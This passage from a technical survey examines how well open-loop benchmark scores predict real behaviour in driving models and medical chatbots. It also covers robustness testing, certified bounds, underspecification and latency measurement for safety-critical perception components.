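| Urban Driver | learned from human driving | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned from human driving | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules; simulates 15 candidate paths and takes the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | simple car-following rule, over twenty years old | 38 | 77 |

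The rank correlation between the two columns, which compares only the order of the planners, is −0.77, though six planners are too few for a precise value. The best forecaster, PDM-Open, has no information about other vehicles.

Dauner and colleagues describe a scene in which the planner with the better open-loop score drives worse. IDM picks a different lane from the human driver and loses most of its open-loop score, but it stays on the road. PDM-Open plans a path along the human's lane and scores well, but when it controls the car, its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

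The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each planned path, so they took those two seconds from PDM-Closed and used a small network to adjust the rest to look more like human driving. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove, so the closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which rewarded both scores.

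### nuScenes scores without a camera

nuPlan's planners do not process images. End-to-end models do, and for several years researchers ranked them on nuScenes recordings by how far the planned path lay from the human one. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, matched the leading models with a small network that had no camera or lidar. Their network did, however, receive the car's past path, which a human had driven.

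In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed that advantage. Their Ego-MLP receives only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They also added a measure of the share of planned paths that hit a curb. The values in the table are averages for one, two and three seconds ahead.

| | Distance from the human path | Paths that hit another road user | Paths that hit a curb |
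|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The model without a camera scores best in the first column. VAD detects nothing when given blank images, yet it matches UniAD on distance error. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and there its current speed and direction are nearly enough to predict its path over the next three seconds. When they halved the speed given to VAD without changing the images, its distance error rose to 3.19 metres. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) confirms this dependence on speed with a separate test, in which setting VAD's speed input to zero raised its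 error by over 800%.

The study includes no closed-loop test, but a car without sensors will clearly hit a pedestrian who steps into the road. The table's rate of collisions with other road users is an open-loop measure, like SparseDrive's, and the comparison shows how little such a rate can depend on perception.

The curb measure moves Ego-MLP behind both camera models, but a model can also score well on this measure by barely moving. With its speed input set to zero, VAD plans to stay almost still and hits a curb in only 1.23% of cases, fewer than any model in the table. Improving a model's score on one measure can also worsen its score on another. UniAD has an optional final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' test, this step lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb hits from 1.72% to 7.83%.

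### Scoring by rules instead of distance

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, no longer compares the planned path with the human one. It simulates four seconds of the planned path on a map, with other road users on their recorded paths, and applies rules:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) ÷ 12

NC is 0 or ½ if the car causes a collision, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC (time to collision) rewards a safe margin, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The test is still open-loop because the model plans once and never receives an image that results from its own driving.

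Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to supply such images. Before any test, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render camera images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The model plans first from the real image, then from each rendered one. The second stage gives the most weight to positions closest to where the model's first plan would have taken it, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

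One check isolates the effect of drift, using a planner called LTF that was trained only on real images. LTF scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, and 44.2 on images rendered from displaced positions. It recognised the road and the vehicles on it about equally well in both sets of rendered images (37.6 and 36.9 out of 100), so the drop in score was probably due to its planning and not the quality of the images.

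To compare the method with closed-loop driving, Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners in nuPlan. The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, and the best single-stage score reached 0.83. The distance from the human path had almost no correlation with it. Most of the improvement over the distance measure therefore came from scoring by rules, and the displaced positions added a little more. The two-stage test also needs fewer runs of the planner, about 13 per scene compared with 80 in closed loop.

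The correlation of 0.89 probably overstates how well the offline score predicts the behaviour of the whole system. The 83 planners are variants of five basic types and, like Schreier and colleagues' detectors, differ greatly in quality, since ten of them only hold a constant speed or acceleration. Both scores are also calculated in much the same way, by multiplying penalties for collisions by an average that includes progress and comfort. The planners received the true positions of other road users, so the correlation doesn't cover perception errors.

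### Eight models on two benchmarks

The most direct evidence on camera-based models comes from *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026). They collected other researchers' published results on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Only eight models had complete results on both, and the rank correlation between their two scores was 0.90. For seven models with the older distance measure, the rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score was −0.36. Lower errors went with slightly better driving, but a correlation this weak among seven models could easily be due to chance.

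With eight models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the rank correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The correlation also depends on the weakest models, and is only 0.60 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. SafeDrive is third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, although it has the best values of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a margin. Repeated runs of a single model on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points, almost as much as the 6-point gap between the top two models.

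Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to its caution, saying that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. This explanation fits poorly with their own description of the scores. All eight results come from a version of Bench2Drive that counts slow driving towards a separate efficiency measure and has a looser time limit.

How the closed-loop score is calculated matters more for safety. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a factor for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route therefore scores 50, one point more than a car that stops safely after 49% of the route. This is a sensible way to compare research models, but an offline score that predicts the driving score well does not necessarily predict harm well.

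In the same study, NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score. Its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying the drivable area score by the progress score, without any collision measure, ranks the models as well as the full formula. As of 2026, the best open-loop scores rank dissimilar driving models in about the same order as a simulator does, but the evidence that they do so for similar models, or for collisions alone, is much weaker.

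### Doctors' questions and patients' questions

With a chatbot, the rest of the system is the user, who decides what to type and what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the same language models with and without a user.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service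 website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| People without a model | odds 1.76 times as high as with a model | no significant difference from people with a model |

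People with a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. Given the odds ratio, this means the control group did so in at most about 48%, which is still low but clearly better. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious conditions. All groups chose the right level of care more often than the 20% expected from guessing, and all tended to underestimate the urgency.

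The conversations show that information was lost at two stages. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model received too little information or misinterpreted it. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of these participants supplied more later. The models made mistakes as well. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most alarming case, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room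 and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second loss occurred when participants chose among the model's suggestions. A model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models mostly met the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people who used it answered correctly.

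The trial's participants read about symptoms rather than having them, and they received £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people would benefit. Better medical knowledge alone could improve users' results only slightly, because the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario. A newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main suggestion harder to overlook. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a related idea by comparing a structured assistant with a plain chatbot from November 2025 to May 2026, but its participants were preparing to see a doctor, not deciding whether to see one.

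### Simulated traffic and simulated patients

Defenders of open-loop tests are largely right to reply that simulators don't fully reproduce the real world either. Li and colleagues themselves note that simulating both realistic images and realistic behaviour remains an open problem.

Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. If they follow their recorded paths, they can drive straight into a test car that has stopped where the original car did not. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, cites a finding that such artefacts caused the vast majority of interventions in one closed-loop simulation. If the simulated drivers react, they need rules to follow, and nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). When IDM is also the planner being tested, the traffic around it follows the same rules, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges as a possible unfair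 advantage.

In one test, Dauner and colleagues had the car repeat exactly what the human driver did. This scored 94 with recorded traffic but 80 with reacting traffic, where PDM-Closed scored 92. The score fell because the replayed car could not respond to traffic that now behaved differently. PDM-Closed also chooses its path by a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own score, so its 92 is not evidence that it drives better than a person.

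Newer simulators improve the images. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares driving models in three simulators that reconstruct real scenes and render them from wherever the car goes. But in the simulator it relies on most, other road users still follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes the same compromise to keep real human paths. Scoring rules may also stop working when moved into a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions Bench2Drive's comfort check, whose thresholds researchers had fitted to expert driving measured ten times a second.

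A few groups have compared simulators with real cars. For *Sim2Val* (2025), researchers took events from road tests, replayed the first two seconds and simulated the next eight. They report a high correlation between the real and simulated values for how well the car kept to its lane and how close it came to others. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi reports that six versions of its driving model ranked the same in its simulator as in real vehicles, with correlations of 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking (in absolute value). Both measures are directly about safety, so these results are more relevant here than another comparison of driving scores. But they are a company's results for its own product, and with only six versions, the true value for late braking could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98.

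Simulated people matched real behaviour less well than simulated traffic did. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. These artificial patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants. For the level of care the relationship was weak, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the artificial patients were either always right or always wrong. A closed-loop test is only as good as its simulated parts, and these artificial patients did not reproduce the confusion that caused most of the real participants' failures.

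### Screening

Offline tests still cost less than tests of the whole system, and some can rule models out. In Codevilla and colleagues' detailed results for the new town, every network with a squared error above 0.01 completed at most 12% of its trips. Networks with an error below 0.007 completed anywhere from 4% to 56%, so a low error there was little evidence that a network would drive well.

Screening models by an offline score only works if the score counts errors that the system cannot recover from. A developer who had screened nuPlan's planners by their distance from the human path would have rejected PDM-Closed and IDM, the two planners that drove best. Leaving the road or planning a path through a pedestrian is a better reason for rejection, because it is wrong whichever lane the human chose. Developers can also check whether a score measures perception by blanking the camera images.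 If the score barely changes, it doesn't.

Offline scores may also be good enough to track progress on a single design. Wang and colleagues report that a team at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures when it enlarged one type of model and its training data. The relationship did not hold between different types of model.

Two recent surveys advise against relying on open-loop scores alone. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats them as auxiliary indicators, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends basing claims on at least one test with real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic. This is reasonable for research, but the closed-loop tests are also far too short to show that a system meets a safety objective. If a model completed all 220 Bench2Drive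 routes without a collision, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that it collides on fewer than about one in 73 similar routes.

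## Robustness experiments

A driving model that completes 220 simulated routes handles the weather, light and sensors on those routes. A robustness experiment measures how much worse the model does when such conditions change. The experimenter either alters inputs whose correct answers are known or collects new inputs from another place or sensor. In experiments from 2026, models that lost only two or three points of accuracy on average lost about thirty under the worst change.

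### Building the criterion

An engineer writing a robustness criterion must decide which changes to test, how strong they may be, and how much performance the component may lose. The changes come from the operational design domain. For a self-driving car, they include sensor faults and weather. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), for example, tests a detector with fewer laser beams (from 32 down to one), fewer working cameras, fog, snow, motion blur and low light.

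The range needs a physical unit where possible, such as fog with visibility down to 50 metres. The tolerated loss might be five percentage points relative to clear daylight. The engineer then reports the worst condition as well as the mean, because the mean can hide it, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% |
| Rain by day | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
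| Dusk | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Night | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Rain and dusk meet the five-point limit, but night misses it by a wide margin. The overall accuracy of 95% also depends on the mix of images. Another 10,000 images of clear days would raise it to 96.5% without any change to the model, while accuracy would be about 84% for a car that drives half its hours at night. Each condition needs enough images for a precise estimate. With 1,000 night images, the 95% confidence interval for night accuracy is about 67% to 73%, but with 50 it would be 57% to 83%. The table has no row for rain at night, where accuracy could be lower than in either condition alone.

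Researchers still often report averages. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a detector on six kinds of corruption at once and gives one score for the mixture. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses the mean over five levels of severity as its main measure. Neither score would reveal a detector that fails only in the heaviest fog. *VisMoDAl* (2025) includes average performance in its definition of corruption robustness and associates worst-case performance with deliberate attacks, but safety engineers also need to know a model's worst-case performance under natural weather conditions.

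### Corrupted images

The standard design for such tests is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, to ImageNet's photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels and divided the sum by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7%, so its errors under corruption were on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's. The score is useful for measuring progress, but a safety engineer can't use it to set a limit because it is relative to AlexNet's errors.

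Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used 42 corruptions at three levels of severity and seven simple on-off changes, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. On 869 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMBench, four of the nine models they compared had these results:

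| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Mean drop (points) | Worst drop (points) | Settings with a drop of over a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 13 |

Qwen3-VL-30B has the smallest mean drop of all nine models, yet in its worst setting it answers only about 61% of the questions correctly. (The mean drops follow from the relative errors that Saxena and colleagues report.) The models also rank differently on average than in the worst case. For example, Molmo2-8B does better than InternVL3.5-4B on average but worse in the worst case. However, with 869 questions, a difference of three points between two models could be chance.

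How strong a corruption looks to people was a poor predictor of its effect on the models. Severe darkening lowered their scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest level of glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Some of the largest drops came from enlarging the image by resampling and from stretching it elastically. Resampling is a routine part of pre-processing, so a careless conversion step could damage a model's answers more than bad weather. An engineer therefore can't test only the highest severity of each corruption and assume that everything milder is safe.

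Turning an image upside down hurt the models more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity, but it also swaps "above" and "below", so the original answers to some questions may no longer be right.

Scores on the underlying benchmark must also depend on the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% with no image at all. Corruption appeared to improve its score slightly. Because clean images add only 7.1 points, a small drop under corruption on this benchmark is not evidence of robust vision.

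Accuracy on clean data doesn't reliably predict robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

### Limits taken from human vision

In these benchmarks, the designers choose the severity levels. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed basing them on human performance instead, on the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's.

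To select the changes, they started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that an altered image can represent. They then looked for matching transformations in two software collections and chose eight, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness. They measured the strength of each change as

visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an image-quality score that agrees well with human opinion. It equals 1 if the altered image is as good as the original. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as 0.

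About 2,000 participants each saw images for a fifth of a second and said whether they contained a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by visual change and found the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. A model meets the frost requirement if its accuracy on images with a visual change of up to 0.84 is no lower than on the originals. A second requirement is that the model's answers stay the same, whether or not they were right, so it can be tested without labels.

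The experiment shows that ImageNet-C covers the wrong range for some image changes. Its frost, noise and defocus blur stop before people begin to struggle, while its brightness changes continue beyond that point. The accuracy requirement can also change how models rank. On compressed images, one of seven networks ranked first on the equivalent benchmark for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, but fifth under the accuracy requirement.

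None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because the test is strict. A model passes only if its estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. Under noise, ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a total of 1.45 points. A model that truly loses nothing would pass such a test only about once in twenty attempts. An engineer who tolerated a loss of 1.5 points would accept ResNet-50 on the same data. Other failures reflected real losses, such as the eight points that one network trained on CIFAR-10 lost when the contrast changed.

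The human limit also depends on the experiment. For frost, it was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. With more participants, a smaller fall in accuracy would be statistically significant, which would lower the limit and make the requirement easier to meet. More importantly, human vision is unrelated to the safety objective. If people can't recognise a car through heavy frost, the automated vehicle still has to avoid hitting it or stay off the road. Human performance is a sensible minimum for a component that replaces human eyes, but the operational design domain may require more.

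### Tests built from known defects

Another way to find relevant changes is to start from the mistakes that models tend to make. Software testers do this with typical programming errors such as division by zero. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts the idea to machine learning. The tester picks a measure of data quality and the type of defect it can expose, adds test data where the measure falls short, and checks whether the model does worse on the added data. The tester can then repeat this with a different measure.

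Sahu and Carlan measured the coverage of test data for a network that marks railway tracks in images. The data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but coverage only accounts for labelled conditions, and the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog, the mean overlap between the marked regions and the true ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Artificial sensor noise reduced the overlap to about 5%.

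Artificial snow raised a stop-sign detector's miss rate from 3.3% to 32.6%. This increase is large enough to justify collecting real images of signs in snow.

Sahu and Carlan treat test data as good when it lowers the model's score, but meaningless images also lower the score. In their most extreme test, they synthesised images that activate combinations of neurons missing from the original data, and the detector missed 98.3% of the signs. The experiment does not show that a camera would ever produce such images, though they advise testers to consider how likely a scenario is in real life and to collect real data where resources allow. Their method is good at finding conditions to investigate, but the miss rates it produces are not estimates of failure rates in use.

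### Attacks and certified bounds

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has calculated to make a model fail. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest, shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

Sahu and Carlan used a repeated version to make their detector report stop signs where there were none, and succeeded in 25.8% of attempts. For lidar, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measures beyond the loss of mAP, including the position of the predicted boxes and the distance of the affected objects from the car. These are closer to what a brake controller needs, for the same reasons as USC and the other danger-weighted scores.

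An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A certified bound does rule out every change up to a stated size. Sahu and Carlan note that formal verification has been feasible only for networks of a few thousand neurons, far smaller than those in vehicles. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a statistical method that works for large networks, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and return the network's most frequent answer. If this answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, no change smaller than

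R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Because p comes from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct, with a certified radius of at least 0.5, on 49% of ImageNet photographs. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and a typical input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Fog that lightened every value by 0.1 would be a change of size 39, almost 80 times larger. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness to small attacks but not to weather. Computing it also takes thousands of runs of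 the network per image, which is too slow for most vehicles.

### New places and other times of day

In a natural-shift test, the experimenter trains a model on data from some places, times or sensors and tests it on unaltered data from others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of such tests. One of them trains a network to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tests it on images from another, where staining and equipment differ. Standard training gave an accuracy of 93.2% on unseen images from the original hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. A developer who had tested only at the original hospitals would have expected about one error in fifteen images, but the rate at the new hospital was nearly one in three.

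*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divides a German collection of traffic-sign photographs into dark and bright images. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy under the shift from night to day, even with just ten types of sign to distinguish. Training with a learned model of how brightness changes improved accuracy by 10 to 20%.

The changes in natural data are real, but several happen at once. A new hospital can differ in its patients as well as its scanner, and its images may also be harder. To separate the effect of the shift from that of harder images, an experimenter can train another model on data from the new hospital and test it there. If that model also does badly, the shift isn't the main problem.

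### Shortcuts behind good GLUE scores

Researchers have used language models to test whether a model gets its answers in the intended way. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the dataset HANS for this purpose. In HANS, as in MNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks, the model decides whether one sentence implies another.

A model can do well on MNLI by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut is right for about nine in ten of the MNLI training examples with such overlap, ignoring finer distinctions between labels. HANS includes many pairs for which it fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". BERT got about 84% of MNLI right, but it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the HANS pairs where the correct answer was "no".

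*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which generalises this to many skills. A tester writes simple cases that any competent model should handle, changes that should not affect the answer (such as a typing error), and changes that should move it in a known direction. BERT and its successor RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on QQP, the GLUE task of recognising questions with the same meaning. But when one question in a pair said "before" and the other "after", with no other difference, BERT wrongly treated nearly all the pairs as equivalent, and RoBERTa about a third.

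These models are now several generations old, and their error rates are not evidence about current ones. The test design remains useful because it tests a skill separately from the dataset on which the model appeared to show it. For a safety-critical system, an engineer could write similar test cases directly from the hazard analysis. For example, a test could check that a pedestrian detector gives the same answer when the pedestrian wears a different coat, as it should.

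### Equal scores, different models

HANS also showed that the same model can differ in robustness from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), varying only the random elements of training. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on sentences like the one about the doctor and the lawyer ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

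D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and found it in models for images, medicine and language. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training images. Mean accuracy was 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With tens of thousands of test images, sampling error accounts for only about 0.2 points of the spread on pixelated images.

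Training can produce many different sets of parameters that do equally well on the training data. Some use shortcuts that fail on pixelated images, but if the ordinary test contains no such images, they get the same score as those that don't. A developer who picks the model with the highest test score is therefore picking almost at random with respect to robustness. More test images of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the shared score more precisely.

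A stress test can distinguish the copies if it includes the conditions under which they behave differently. The result also applies only to the trained parameters that were tested, so engineers have to repeat the robustness tests if they retrain the network, even with the same data and program.

### Artificial and real fog

A stress test that uses artificial corruptions is useful only if it predicts failures under natural ones, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that resisted artificial changes were often no better than others on photographs with natural variations. Training on larger and more varied data helped most.

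*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) disputes this conclusion. It found that training on artificially distorted images could improve performance on real changes in texture and local detail, such as blur, but did not help with other changes, such as a change of country. The two results are compatible if artificial corruptions predict natural failures of a similar physical kind and little else.

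A good robustness score may only mean that the model has seen the same types of corruption before. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their car detector, RoboDistill, had an average precision of 86.7% under artificial fog and snow, compared with 62.6% for LoGoNet, an earlier detector. But they had first trained part of RoboDistill to restore images with every type of corruption in the benchmark they then used. Training on expected weather is good engineering, and the gain may well carry over to real fog. But it is weaker evidence about conditions the model has never encountered, which is the problem Song and colleagues set out to solve. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* avoids this difficulty by training only on clean data.

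Natural data would settle whether results in artificial fog hold in real fog, but it is scarce where it is most needed. The public driving images that Herd and colleagues analysed contained only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. More data is available for fog alone. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* describes the DENSE dataset, which has about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, with real fog at visibilities of 20 to 100 metres, and 1,500 more from a fog chamber. An engineer could run several candidate models on both real and artificial fog and compare how much performance each model loses. If the models rank in the same order and lose similar amounts, artificial fog can replace real fog in further tests of that kind. Without this comparison, it is reasonable to treat a failure in artificial fog as a warning,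 but not to approve a model because it passes.

### Robustness or an incomplete specification

Pai doubts that robustness should be a separate property and would count robustness failures in the same error budget as all other failures. He compares this with the guidance for conventional aviation software, which treats a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. He thinks the remedy is to include abnormal and extreme inputs in the description of the operational design domain.

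Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that a description of the domain will always be coarse, because engineers can list weather, road types and traffic participants, but the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. They therefore also count the brittleness of neural networks as a source of failure, for example when a network overlooks a stop sign because of a specially designed patch in the scene. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) likewise separates ordinary errors from those caused by a shift in the data and those caused by an attacker.

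Pai's approach works best for changes that engineers can name and whose frequency they can measure, such as fog at an airport. It doesn't work for attacks, because the attacker, rather than the environment, determines which images appear and how often. It also can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list. In both cases, robustness tests provide information that a better description of the domain could not.

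A single error budget is too coarse even for fog, because a sign detector can stay within it on average and still fail far too often in fog. The engineer can avoid this by deriving a separate limit for fog from the safety objective. If fog occurs in 5% of taxi operations, the detector misses 10% of images in clear weather, and misses are independent within each kind of weather, the detector can miss about 19% of images in fog and still meet the objective. This is a tolerated loss of nine percentage points relative to clear weather, and it would be smaller if fog made the detector miss the same sign in image after image.

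## Timing measurements

Most of the tests described so far ignore how long the computation takes. On the road, the scene changes while the processor is working, so a bounding box that matched a pedestrian's position when the camera took the image may be in the wrong place by the time the brake controller receives it.

### A deadline and a thousand runs

An engineer can derive a deadline from the vehicle, much as Pai derived a miss rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 19 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 12.1 metres, which leaves 6.9 metres, or half a second, before braking must begin. The brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. The tracking software needs three more images to confirm the pedestrian, which takes another 0.2 seconds at 15 images a second. That leaves the component 100 milliseconds (ms) to process an image. If it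 takes 400 ms, the car is still doing 29 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian, even if the component detects the pedestrian correctly.

In an invented test of this component, 980 of 1,000 runs take 50 ms, 18 take 80 ms and two take 400 ms. Engineers can describe its speed in several ways:

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | images processed per second | 19.5 |
| Mean latency | average time from image to answer | 51 ms |
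| 99% tail latency | time that 99% of runs do not exceed | 80 ms |
| 99.9% tail latency | time that 99.9% of runs do not exceed | 400 ms |
| Worst-case execution time | upper bound on any run on this hardware | unknown, at least 400 ms |

The mean and 99th-percentile latencies are well below the deadline, but the 99.9th-percentile latency is four times the deadline. The table can't establish the worst-case execution time, because run 1,001 might take longer than any before it.

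Increasing throughput can also increase latency. If the processor handled eight images together in 200 ms, throughput would double to 40 images a second, but every result would miss the deadline. That trade-off might be acceptable in a data centre, but not in a brake controller.

### Scoring the answer against the present

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a score that combines speed and accuracy, which they call streaming accuracy. The evaluator plays a video at its real speed. Whenever a new frame arrives, the evaluator takes the latest output the program has finished and compares it with the true objects in the new frame. If the program finishes output ŷⱼ at time sⱼ, and frame i arrives at time tᵢ with true objects yᵢ, the rule is

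φ(tᵢ) = the largest j for which sⱼ < tᵢ

streaming score = L({(yᵢ, ŷ_φ(tᵢ)) for all frames i})

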